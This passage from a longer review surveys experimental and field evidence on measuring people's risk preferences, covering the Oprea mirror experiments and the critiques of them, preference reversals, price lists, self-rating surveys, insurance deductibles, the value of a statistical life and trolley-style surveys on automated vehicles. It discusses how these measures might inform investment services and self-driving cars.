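The most useful difference between the two experiments' results concerns branch independence, the part of the independence axiom that Allais's choices break. It says that if two lotteries share an outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome in both must not change which lottery you prefer. In Ohio, 82% of participants wanted this rule to choose for them, compared with 40% in Bonn. The Ohio participants violated the rule after selecting it in only 22 cases. They changed their lottery choices in 55% of those cases and never simply dropped the rule. In Bonn, participants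 clearly rejected the rule more often than they corrected their choices. So people's attitude to an axiom, like their attitude to a lottery, depends on how an experimenter presents it.

Both experiments give a biased count of mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out everyone who never wanted the axiom, who are the people most likely to break it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues count a participant as rejecting an axiom if she never selected it, broke it by accident and then clicked through the revision screens. The other studies they review also have mixed results. People who revisit their choices without being shown an axiom tend to move closer to expected utility theory, but people who read arguments against their choices, as in Slovic and Tversky's experiment, often keep those choices, even when the payments are real.

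### Taking the risk out of the lottery

Risk preferences should not affect a choice that involves no risk. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea used this idea to test Tversky and Kahneman's fourfold pattern. He had people value each lottery alongside a riskless counterpart, which he calls its mirror.

A participant reads about 100 boxes, of which, say, 90 contain $25 each and 10 contain nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opens one box at random and pays her what is inside. In the mirror version, it opens all the boxes, adds up the contents and pays her a hundredth of the total, which is $22.50 for certain. In both versions she works down a list of sure amounts that rise in steps of $1, choosing on each row between the boxes and the sure amount. The row where she switches shows what the boxes are worth to her. One participant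 in five received a bonus based on a randomly chosen row.

The mirror's correct value doesn't depend on the participant's attitude to risk. If she switches at $19, she has accepted $19 in place of $22.50, and no risk preference can justify that.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. The fourfold pattern appeared in both, and was about 97% as strong in the mirrors. Loss aversion also appeared in both, and was about 80% as strong in the mirrors. Oprea measured it by how large a possible gain people needed before they would accept an even chance of losing $10 or $15. People who showed these patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). If the patterns were tastes about risk, people should show them only in lotteries, but just 14% of participants did so.

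Oprea concludes that much of what economists call probability weighting and loss aversion is a mistake people make because valuing something that comes in pieces takes effort. The results barely changed when he used four boxes instead of 100, which suggests that hard arithmetic is not the cause. But having participants state a value outright instead of working down a list changed their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. With university students and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern shrank in both lotteries and mirrors. It was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, while loss aversion was only 54% as strong.

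### The dispute over Oprea's data

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) re-analysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and attributed his results to his instructions. Before valuing the lotteries and mirrors, each participant answered four multiple-choice questions about a simple lottery and four about its mirror, and 75% got at least one wrong. The other 25% largely valued the mirrors correctly but valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

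On the blog Data Colada, the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn, one of the four critics, adds a check that doesn't rely on those questions. Nobody who understands the task should value a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. About 3% of participants in earlier experiments gave incoherent values of this sort, compared with 21% in Oprea's. Another critique, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of participants in the mirror task valued 90 full boxes below 10. The 21% and 55% figures are so far apart that they probably don't measure quite the same thing.

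Confusion matters so much here because random answers can imitate the fourfold pattern. Imagine that 100 people value mirrors on a list that runs from $0 to $25. Sixty of them answer correctly, and the other 40 pick a row at random, which averages out at $12.50:

| Mirror | Correct value | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 boxes with $25 | $2.50 | 0.6 × 2.50 + 0.4 × 12.50 = $6.50 | $2.50 |
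| 90 boxes with $25 | $22.50 | 0.6 × 22.50 + 0.4 × 12.50 = $18.50 | $22.50 |

On average the group seems to overvalue the small share and undervalue the large one, although no individual applies any weighting. If the same 40 people also answer the lottery questions at random, their errors in the two tasks will be correlated as well. Simonsohn argues that this probably happened in Oprea's experiment.

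Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach participants the task. Participants had to keep trying until they got each one right, and their error rate fell sharply as they went along. He also shows that the critics' result depends heavily on using the median. Among people who made no errors, the average value of every mirror he examined still differs from the correct one in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Among those who made one or two errors, the median also differs in that direction.

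Oprea adds that about three quarters of deviations in mirrors go in that direction. Random answers would produce a similar skew, which weakens this evidence. On a list from $0 to $25, 90% of the range lies above the correct value of the 10-box mirror, and 75% lies above that of the 25-box mirror.

His best evidence is that the correlation between lotteries and mirrors stays about as strong among people who made no errors. The critics' working paper did not address this correlation, but Simonsohn's argument about random answers could apply even to these participants, since by his count 12.4% of them still gave incoherent values.

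The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that random error can produce behaviour that looks like prospect theory, and that earlier experimenters paid too little attention to such error. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also denies that his article rejects prospect theory, which he regards as a description of behaviour that leaves its causes open. Those causes are what matter for designing a system's policy.

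Choices between two options would avoid the problem with lists, because random answers would pull the results towards an even split. But the two experiments of this kind contradict each other. Simonsohn reports that George Wu, another of the critics, found people more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones with lotteries, but found no such difference with mirrors. However, only about half of Wu's participants took the 10% lottery. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices about mirrors and lotteries.

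### Uncertain and changing answers

People can understand a task and still not know what a lottery is worth to them. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked participants, after they had valued a lottery, how certain they were that their answer reflected its true value to them. Less certain participants gave values that depended less on the probabilities, so they overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones by more. When Enke and Graeber made the lotteries harder to evaluate, participants became less certain and their values moved further towards the middle.

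Their explanation is that someone who doesn't know what a 10% chance is worth starts from a middling value and adjusts too little. This would make the weighting function flat in the middle, as Tversky and Kahneman found it to be, even if no one preferred to weight probabilities that way. It also suggests a simple addition to any questionnaire, which is to ask the client how sure she is of her answer. The service has less reason to act on an answer she is unsure of.

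Another sign of uncertainty is that people answer the same question differently on different occasions. Tversky and Kahneman's students did so when asked several days apart, but they may have forgotten their earlier answers or been in a different mood. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked some questions several times in a row and told participants in advance that they would. A large majority still varied their answers.

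Forgetting can't explain this, and some participants even paid a small fee to let a coin toss decide. They seem to have been hedging between two options that each had some appeal. Expected utility theory gives no reason for such hedging, because a coin toss between two lotteries can never have a higher expected utility than the better of the two. Some inconsistency is therefore a deliberate departure from the theory. A service that asks only once can't tell deliberate inconsistency from carelessness, and will treat one of several possible answers as the client's settled view.

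Random slips also can't account for everything in the previous section's experiments. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 common ratio problem, most people took the safer option at first and the riskier one once the probabilities had been divided by four. If everyone obeyed the independence axiom but picked the wrong option by mistake less than half the time, the mistakes could shrink the majority for the option most people truly preferred, but that option would still win in both questions.

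The replication in 19 countries is less decisive, because people were almost evenly split over the scaled-down options. Careless answers would produce roughly the same split if the options were close in value. Some of the common ratio effect may therefore reflect a real preference for certainty, and some may occur only because the scaled-down choice is harder.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

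In nearly all of these experiments people read the probabilities, whereas users of an autonomous system mostly learn them by using it. To compare these two ways of learning, psychologists give some participants a written description of each lottery and give others two unlabelled buttons. Each press of a button shows one outcome drawn from that button's lottery, and participants can press as often as they like before they choose which lottery to play for real. Rare outcomes typically influence their choices less than those of participants who read the descriptions. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

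Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018). They found a robust gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience, and its size depended on the type of problem. The largest cause was that people learning from experience stopped sampling too soon and often never saw the rare outcome. The gap remained even when this sampling error was close to zero. In problems with one safe and one risky option, people also seemed to weight probabilities differently depending on how they had learned them.

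The delivery robot from the first section shows how small samples can mislead. On the main road, the bridge is up on 10% of trips, and the customer then waits 100 minutes. After ten deliveries, about 35% of customers (0.9 to the tenth power) will never have had that wait, while about 26% will have had it at least twice. Even if everyone has the same attitude to delay, customers who have had more of these waits will be more likely to ask for the back streets. Someone who studied only their choices would wrongly conclude that their attitudes to delay differ.

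Suppose these customers had filled in a questionnaire stating the 10% chance. Many of them might have rejected the main road and then used it happily for weeks. That would not show that their stated preference was wrong, because they answered the questionnaire knowing the right odds, though possibly giving too much weight to the bridge, and then judged the road from too few trips. Experience is even less informative for rarer risks. If a self-driving car brakes hard for no reason on one trip in 200, about 78% of passengers will not have encountered the fault after 50 trips.

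Some of this is easy to correct, because the company can tell a person about the bridge if she has never encountered it. But the gap that remains in Wulff and colleagues' results suggests that even fully informed people may answer differently depending on how they learned the odds, in which case there is no neutral way to ask the question.

### How much of the departure is a mistake

These causes overlap, and no experiment divides the departures neatly among them. Someone unsure what a lottery is worth will give noisy answers and will probably also be quick to revise them when a rule appears on the screen. The evidence still allows a rough ranking of the causes.

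Of these departures, the fourfold pattern is the least likely to be a real preference when it is measured by having people work down a list of sure amounts. Oprea and his critics disagree about why it appears in mirrors, which carry no risk, but both treat it as an error there. They also disagree about how much the same error affects lotteries, in his experiment and in earlier ones. Among the 25% of participants who answered every comprehension question correctly, the typical person still showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, so some of it may be a real preference. Loss aversion is somewhat more likely to be one, because it weakened more than the fourfold pattern did when Oprea removed the risk, especially among students playing for higher stakes.

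Violations of the independence axiom are the hardest to dismiss. When people saw that their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they corrected the choices only about a third of the time, and some of those corrections were probably just compliance. They dropped the rule in 16% of conflicts in the laboratory and 24% online. In Bonn, the people who took a clear position mostly rejected the axioms they had broken. People neither corrected nor defended a large share of the violations.

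An investment service can at least sort its own clients' answers in this way. It can show a client two answers that conflict, explain the conflict in terms of her own money, and let her change either answer or neither. If she values a worse lottery above a better one, the service can safely treat that as a slip. If she still wants to pay extra for certainty after seeing what it costs her, the service has a much better reason to respect that preference than it had from her original answer.

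## Surveys, lottery tasks and everyday behaviour compared

An investment service that wants to know how a client feels about risk can ask her to price a gamble, choose between two gambles, or rate herself on a scale. It can also look at the risks she already takes. If she has a single risk preference, all these elicitation methods should make her look equally cautious, apart from some noise. By 1971, psychologists had found that the prices a person puts on gambles are often inconsistent with her choices between the same gambles.

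### Preference reversals

A typical experiment uses a pair of bets like this one:

- 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1 (average: $3.86)
- 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50 (average: $3.85)

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) had students choose between a likely small win and a long shot at a larger one, and separately name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students asked a higher price for the long shot every time they had chosen the likely win. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

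Someone who puts a higher price on one bet but chooses the other can lose money without playing either. Suppose she values the long shot at $5 and the likely win at $3.70, but would choose the likely win. A trader can sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the likely win, and buy that back for $3.70. She then has neither bet and $1.30 less than she started with.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) suspected that the psychologists had run careless experiments, and set out to make preference reversal disappear. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, they paid one group a flat fee and another according to its answers. Among people who chose the likely win, 56% of answers were reversals in the flat-fee group and 70% in the other. The opposite reversal was much rarer, at 11% and 13%.

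The usual explanation is that people asked to name a price start from the $16 prize, because both are sums of money, and adjust downwards too little. When they choose between lotteries instead, they give more attention to the probabilities. If this explanation is right, neither the price nor the choice accurately measures a preference that people had before they were asked.

William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Lise Vesterlund (2010) found a similar split in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*. When people named prices for gambles, they showed Tversky and Kahneman's fourfold pattern. When they chose between each gamble and its average value for certain, their individual decisions could not be distinguished from random ones. The split remained when participants could review and edit their answers. An investment service that fitted a weighting function to the prices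 its clients named might therefore predict their other prices well but their choices between portfolios badly.

### Price lists and real stakes

The price lists in the previous sections compared one lottery with a rising series of sure amounts. Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, instead kept the prizes fixed and changed the probability. On each of ten rows, the participant chooses between option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. These are five of the rows:

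| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral person takes A on the first four rows and B on the rest. Each further A is a sign of caution, except on the last row, where B is certain to pay more. At the end, the experimenter draws one row at random and pays the participant for her choice on it, which gives her a reason to treat every row as if it were the only one. This reasoning relies on the independence axiom, which is a problem when the method is used to study people who violate it. Some participants switch back and forth between the options, so no single risk attitude fits their answers. *Higher-order risk preferences in social settings* reports that 13% of participants did so in Holt and Laury's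 experiment and 11% in its own.

With the small prizes in the table, participants chose A on 5.2 rows on average. Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20. The average was 4.9 when these larger prizes were imaginary and 6.0 when they were real. At 90 times the original prizes, which made the top prize $346.50, the averages were 5.3 for imaginary prizes and 7.2 for real ones. Someone who chooses A on row 7 at those stakes gives up about $76 on average for safety. People evidently didn't foresee how readily they would make that trade.

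Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that everyone had completed the small-stakes list first, so the order of the tasks might explain some of the increase in caution. Holt and Laury repeated the experiment without that order and still found more caution at high real stakes but not at high imaginary ones. Other experiments gave mixed results, and several found no difference between real and hypothetical payment. But an investment service is most likely to ask a hypothetical question about a large sum, and Holt and Laury's results suggest that the answer may make the client look more willing to take risks than she is.

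### Thirty-nine measures on the same people

Laboratory methods might disagree about how cautious people are in general and still agree about who is more cautious than whom. That would be enough for a designer who only wants to sort customers into a few groups. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested this with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, each of whom spent a day in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures of risk taking:

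- 22 self-ratings, including answers about hypothetical situations such as white-water rafting
- 9 scores from eight behavioural tasks, seven of which paid real money
- 8 reports of how often people did risky things, such as smoking, drinking and gambling

The average correlation between a self-rating and a task was only 0.06. At that correlation, if a company used a self-rating to divide its customers into a cautious half and a bold half, about 52% of the bold half would also be in the bold half on a typical task, compared with 50% by chance. This assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

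The tasks also correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.08 on average. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from boldest to most cautious on each task, people's average ranks looked almost like averages of random ranks.

Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, looked more closely at six of the paid tasks, including Holt and Laury's price list. In one, participants earned money by pumping up a virtual balloon and lost it if the balloon burst, and nobody counted as risk seeking. In another, they turned over cards that could win or lose money, and 79% counted as risk seeking. Only 13% of participants were classed the same way, as cautious or risk seeking, on all six tasks, compared with the 9% that shuffling participants at random would have produced.

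Pedroni and colleagues tested whether people follow prospect theory consistently, with different tasks bringing out different parts of it, by fitting the theory to each person's choices in three of the tasks. The median coefficient of loss aversion was 1.64 in one set of lotteries and 1.36 in another, but 0.43 in the card task, which would mean that people cared less than half as much about losses as about gains. The correlations between people's parameters in different tasks were no higher than 0.12. If a designer measured a customer's loss aversion in one task and built it into a policy for another setting, the policy would rely on a measure that wasn't consistent even between tasks in the same laboratory.

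### Agreement and stability in half a million people

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, gathered data from 33 long-running surveys, which covered 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. The average correlation between any two measures was 0.17. This is how the results compare with those from Basel and Berlin:

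| Correlation | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Between different self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Between reports of different risky behaviours | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Between different tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Between self-ratings and tasks | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |
| Same self-rating, repeated | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Same report of behaviour, repeated | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Same task, repeated | 0.46 | 0.25 |

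The last three rows need some care because the two studies used different methods. Frey and colleagues tested 109 of their participants again after six months, while Bagaïni and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. In both studies, the tasks were much less reliable than the other two types of measure. The figures are averages, and reliability varied widely among reports of behaviour, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters.

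Random error in the tasks could hide a real connection with self-ratings. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With the average figures from Frey and colleagues, this gives

0.06 ÷ √(0.68 × 0.46) ≈ 0.11

The corrected figure is nearly twice as high but still very low. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Agreement depended much more on whether two measures were of the same type and covered the same part of life, such as driving or investment.

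*Measuring time and risk preferences*, however, reports that two choice tasks gave reliable results that were very stable over time. People's scores correlated well with the financial decisions they reported, but mostly not with important decisions in other areas. A well-made lottery task may therefore measure people's attitudes to financial risk but not to most other risks, which would make it more useful to an investment service than to a car company.

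The self-ratings and reports of behaviour do seem to measure something in common. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from their data, a single score for what the measures share, much as psychologists derive general intelligence from a set of mental tests. Among people tested twice, six months apart, the two scores had a correlation of 0.85, higher than for almost any individual measure. But the general factor explained little or nothing of how people behaved in the tasks, and only part of the variation in the other measures. All the factors together explained 31% of the variation across the 39 measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total.

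There is some evidence for a stable risk preference, but almost all of it comes from self-reports. Even this preference changes over a lifetime. Bagaïni and colleagues found that people's self-ratings agreed less the further apart in time they were made, and were most stable in middle age. A service that asks a client about her risk preference when she is 22 should probably ask again later.

### A single question from 0 to 10

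The best-known self-rating comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey. It asks people whether they are generally prepared to take risks or try to avoid them, on a scale from 0 to 10. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Individual risk attitudes*, analysed the answers from the 2004 survey, which covered 22,019 people. The most common answer was 5, and about 7% of people chose 0.

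To test whether answers to the survey question matched choices made for money, interviewers visited another 450 people at home, chosen to represent the adult population of Germany. Each participant answered the question and, at least 20 minutes later, made 20 choices between a 50% chance of €300 and a sure amount, which rose from €0 to €190 in steps of €10. One participant in seven was paid real money according to their decision in a randomly selected choice. About 78% accepted some sure amount below the gamble's average payout of €150, which is close to the 81% whom Holt and Laury classed as risk averse at comparable stakes.

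In the German experiment by Dohmen and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more willing to take risks wanted a larger sure payment before they would give up a lottery, even after controlling for age, sex, height and many other characteristics. This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.06 in Basel and Berlin, because with 450 people even a correlation of about 0.12 is statistically significant at the 1% level. The experiment shows that the link exists, but the link may still be far too weak for a service to predict how a particular client would choose.

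The survey also asked for separate ratings in five areas of life. Answers in different areas typically had correlations of around 0.5, so people who were bold about sport tended to be bold about money too, with many exceptions. Dohmen and colleagues compared how well all six ratings predicted four kinds of behaviour. The best predictor was always the rating for the matching area:

| Behaviour | Best predictor: willingness to take risks in | Relative rise in its probability |
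|---|---|---|
| Someone in the household holds shares | Financial matters | 34% |
| Plays sport at least monthly | Sports and leisure | 22% |
| Is self-employed | Career | 43% |
| Smokes | Health | 20% |

Each rise corresponds to an increase of one standard deviation in the rating, which is between two and three points on the scale. The general question was a weaker predictor in each area, but it was the only one that predicted all four behaviours. The survey also included an imaginary lottery, asking people how much of €100,000 they would put into an asset equally likely to double or halve in value. Their answers predicted whether they held shares, but not whether they smoked or worked for themselves.

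That lottery was imaginary, so this comparison can't show that a self-rating is better than a paid task. The data from Frey and colleagues allow a better comparison because most of their tasks paid real money. Reports of risky behaviour had an average correlation of 0.13 with self-ratings and 0.03 with the tasks.

### How people arrive at their rating

It is odd that a vague question with nothing at stake does better than a precise one with money attached. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked 3,493 people to rate their risk preference and then asked what they had been thinking of. Most said they had thought of their own behaviour and experiences, while fewer had compared themselves with others.

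People mostly thought of familiar risks that they had taken voluntarily. Investments, relationships, traffic and careers came up most often, with more than 600 mentions each. Gambling, which most laboratory tasks resemble, had 119 mentions and was the risk that people most often regretted. One respondent described buying a horse and never telling a partner, a kind of risk that standard questionnaires don't cover.

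Nine readers then saw only what the respondents had written, typically about ten words, and guessed their ratings. The average guess had a correlation of 0.27 with the real rating. That is modest, but people's close acquaintances do about as well in similar studies. The result suggests that a rating summarises evidence that other people would interpret in much the same way.

This explains much of the self-rating's advantage. Someone who answers the question draws on years of decisions about jobs, houses and marriages, and knows which ones she regretted or had no choice about. A task records what she does in a few minutes with unfamiliar rules and modest sums. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* makes the related point that a task puts people in an artificial choice situation, whereas a rating reflects how they have responded to real ones. Arslan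 and colleagues suggest that the question's vagueness may even help by letting each person choose her most telling examples.

Those examples are a problem for self-driving cars. Under traffic, people mentioned cars 278 times and bicycles 172 times, but aeroplanes only 33 times, buses 18 times and trains once. They were thinking of risks they controlled. A passenger in a driverless car has no more control than a bus passenger, so even if a high rating shows that she likes to drive fast, the car's designer may not be able to infer from it how fast she likes to be driven.

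### Do self-ratings only predict other self-ratings?

Much of the behaviour that self-ratings predict is also self-reported. Someone who likes to think of herself as daring may rate herself highly for risk-taking and also exaggerate how much she drinks, so the two answers would agree even if she took few risks. Psychologists call this shared method variance. Bagaïni and colleagues accept that it makes the closer agreement between self-ratings and reports of behaviour less surprising.

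The objection is weaker for some behaviours than for others. Owning shares and being self-employed are matters of fact that leave little room for exaggeration. The 450 Germans' ratings also predicted, though weakly, the choices they made for real money. Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which self-reports had correlations of about 0.5 with reports by people who knew the person, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. However, this research still relied on people's reports to judge the self-reports. Bagaïni and colleagues call for tests against records such as hospital visits, share portfolios and arrests, and note that few such studies exist. Until there are more, it's reasonable to believe that self-ratings predict behaviour better than most laboratory tasks do, but not to trust any particular estimate of how much better.

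A rating can predict behaviour well because it reflects more than risk preference, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy it into a policy. One elderly respondent listed getting into the bathtub as a risk. A low rating from that person may reflect frailty rather than a strong dislike of risk. Dohmen and colleagues found that people with higher household incomes rated themselves as more willing to take risks (the correlation was 0.20), perhaps because a bad outcome would hurt them less. They also point out that people may give different ratings for driving and sport because they disagree about how dangerous each activity is. These influences make the rating more useful for forecasting, but a designer would rather know what the client wants once a system has the correct odds and her financial details.

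It is also unclear how to turn the rating into a policy. Dohmen and colleagues come closest by comparing people's ratings with their answers about the imaginary €100,000. They measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who is risk neutral about money and higher for more cautious people. For a person with no wealth, a rating of 0 corresponds to a coefficient of about 2.9, and each further point lowers it by 0.381. A rating of 7 therefore gives about 0.2 (2.9 − 7 × 0.381), which is almost risk neutral, and a rating of 10 gives a negative coefficient, which means risk seeking.

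The relationship between the rating and the coefficient is an average based on two hypothetical answers, and richer people get a higher coefficient for the same rating, so it would be rash to apply it to an individual client's pension. At most, the rating can be used to sort clients into broad groups, which is also how many investment services use their risk questionnaires.

### Insurance deductibles

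Designers who distrust both surveys and laboratory tasks may prefer to study what people do with their own money. Insurance is a good place to start, because the insurer knows the prices it offered and can estimate each customer's chance of a claim. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), Levon Barseghyan, Francesca Molinari and colleagues studied the deductibles that 4,170 American households chose for car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a claim the household pays itself, so a policy with a lower deductible offers more protection and costs more.

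Many households paid more for low deductibles than they could expect to save. Barseghyan and colleagues estimated how much of this came from the curve of the utility function and how much from treating small probabilities as larger than they are. The second factor was important. The weights they estimated are surprisingly close to those from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for losses, even though that formula came from hypothetical choices:

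| Chance of a claim | Weight in the insurance data | Weight from the 1992 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6% |
| 5% | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 16% | 17% |

Suppose a driver with a 5% chance of a claim can lower her deductible from $500 to $250. This saves her $12.50 on average, but giving the chance of a claim a weight of 11% makes it worth about $27.50 to her, even before any ordinary risk aversion. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this extra weight. People evidently violate the theory in annual contracts with real money at stake, as well as in laboratories.

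A household's choice of insurance deductible can't show on its own whether the household knows its chance of a claim but gives it extra weight, or misjudges that chance. The household also had only a few deductibles to choose from, so its choice is consistent with a range of attitudes to risk.

A household's caution can also vary from one insurance policy to another. Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum (2011) compared the car and home deductibles chosen by the same households. They rejected the hypothesis that each household had a single level of risk aversion, and found that many were more cautious about their homes than about their cars. An insurer that saw only the car policies of those households would have underestimated their caution about their homes.

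### The value of a statistical life

Deductibles concern money, whereas the most important risks on the road are injury and death. Economists measure how people trade money against small risks of death by the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = payment for a small change in risk ÷ the change in risk

Say a job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar one and carries an extra risk of death of 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people take it, together they earn an extra $10 million and, on average, one of them dies because of the extra risk. The value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death, and it doesn't measure what a person is worth.

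Economists usually estimate the figure by comparing wages across jobs with different death rates, while trying to hold education, experience and industry constant. The result is a revealed preference only if workers know the risks. If workers in the example believe the extra risk is 1 in 50,000, their demand for $1,000 implies a value of $50 million, but an economist who uses the official death rate will report $10 million.

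Income and alternatives affect the figure too. A worker with rent to pay may take the job for an extra $300, which would put the value at $3 million, even though she wants to stay alive just as much. In a town with one large employer, she may take it for no extra pay.

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because researchers can state the risk and ask everyone the same question. But people's answers vary too little with the size of the risk. Someone who would pay $100 to reduce her risk of death by 1 in 100,000 should pay nearly $200 for a reduction twice as large. If she says $120, her first answer implies a value of $10 million per statistical life and her second implies $6 million. Ikuho Kochi, Bryan Hubbell and Randall Kramer (2006) pooled earlier estimates and found that the average from wage studies was roughly three times the average from surveys.

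Governments still have to pick one method. The US Department of Transportation bases its guidance on wage studies, partly because survey answers don't rise in proportion to the risk. It valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023 dollars, and it adjusts this figure as prices and incomes rise. A safety rule that would prevent ten deaths a year therefore has an annual benefit of $132 million, which officials compare with its cost. They count injuries as fractions of a death, from 0.003 for a minor injury to 0.593 for a critical one.

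The British Department for Transport relies instead on a survey from the late 1990s, and its value for preventing a road death was a little over £2 million in the early 2020s. Researchers first asked people what they would pay to avoid a non-fatal injury that was certain to happen, and then what risk of death they would accept in a medical treatment for it. Multiplying the two trade-offs gave the value without asking people to price tiny risks of death directly. The second question is a hypothetical lottery, and the calculation assumes that people answer it in line with expected utility theory. The departures from that theory that Kahneman and Tversky found among students may therefore also affect the British value, and so influence which roads get crash barriers.

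The American guidance applies the same value to everyone, regardless of income, age or mode of travel. If a taxi company instead estimated the value from each passenger's own spending, it would get lower figures for poorer passengers. If it then used those figures as the crash penalty in its cars' objective function, the cars would take more risks when carrying poorer passengers.

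## Surveys and simulator studies of how automated vehicles should take risks

Studies of wages and insurance measure what people will give up to change their own risks. A self-driving car also endangers pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, and no market shows how much risk its passengers would accept to protect those people. Researchers have therefore asked people how these cars should drive. The best-known surveys concern crashes that the car can no longer avoid.

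### Crashes with certain outcomes

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys in the United States for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In a typical question, pedestrians suddenly appear in front of a self-driving car, which can either stay on course and kill them or swerve and kill its passenger. In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval fell to 23%. Fewer participants approved when they imagined themselves or a relative in the car, but even then approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

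People liked the idea of others owning cars that minimise deaths, but wanted to buy a car that would protect them. In the last survey, participants rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 if the government required the car to minimise deaths.

People gave one answer about what is right and another about what they would want for themselves. Both sets of answers are hypothetical, so the difference isn't a gap between what people say and what they do. A carmaker that asked only one of these questions would get a clear but misleading result.

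The Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in 2018, collected almost 40 million answers to similar dilemmas from 233 countries and territories. People mostly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025), a laboratory experiment with 34 people, found similar preferences. But visitors to the website knew who would die in each case, so their answers rank outcomes and don't measure risk preferences, such as whether they would prefer a 1% chance of killing five people to a 4% chance of killing one.

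A doctoral thesis by Krügel (2024), *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, collects the objections to such dilemmas. Engineers point out that sensor data are noisy, so a real car can never predict exactly what will happen. Some philosophers doubt that a car with too little control to avoid a crash would have enough control to choose whom it hits. Neither objection applies to questions about small risks in ordinary traffic.

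### The chance of a crash and its severity

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, added probabilities to the trolley dilemma. They ran three online studies with 1,011 Americans, each of whom judged one situation. In the first study, a runaway trolley was heading for five people but could be diverted towards one. When the five were certain to die unless it was diverted, 92% of participants wanted to divert it. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% wanted to.

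In the second study, fewer people wanted to divert the trolley as the chance of escape rose to 20%, 50% and then 80%. At 80%, 49% were in favour. At that level, both options have the same expected number of deaths, because a 20% chance of killing five people averages out at one death.

The third study moved to the road. An empty self-driving car approaches a narrow stretch and must endanger either five road workers on one side or a single worker on the other. The chance of hitting the single worker is always 1%:

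| Chance of hitting the group of five | Expected deaths per 1,000 trips if the car endangers the group | Expected deaths per 1,000 trips if it endangers the single worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 50 | 10 |
| 0.8% | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 10 |

In the top row, 90% chose to endanger the single worker. That share fell with each row, much as it had with the trolley. Someone who only wanted to avoid a collision would endanger the group in every row except the first. Someone who wanted to minimise expected deaths would endanger the single worker in the first three rows and be indifferent in the last. Overall, the participants' choices were closer to minimising expected deaths.

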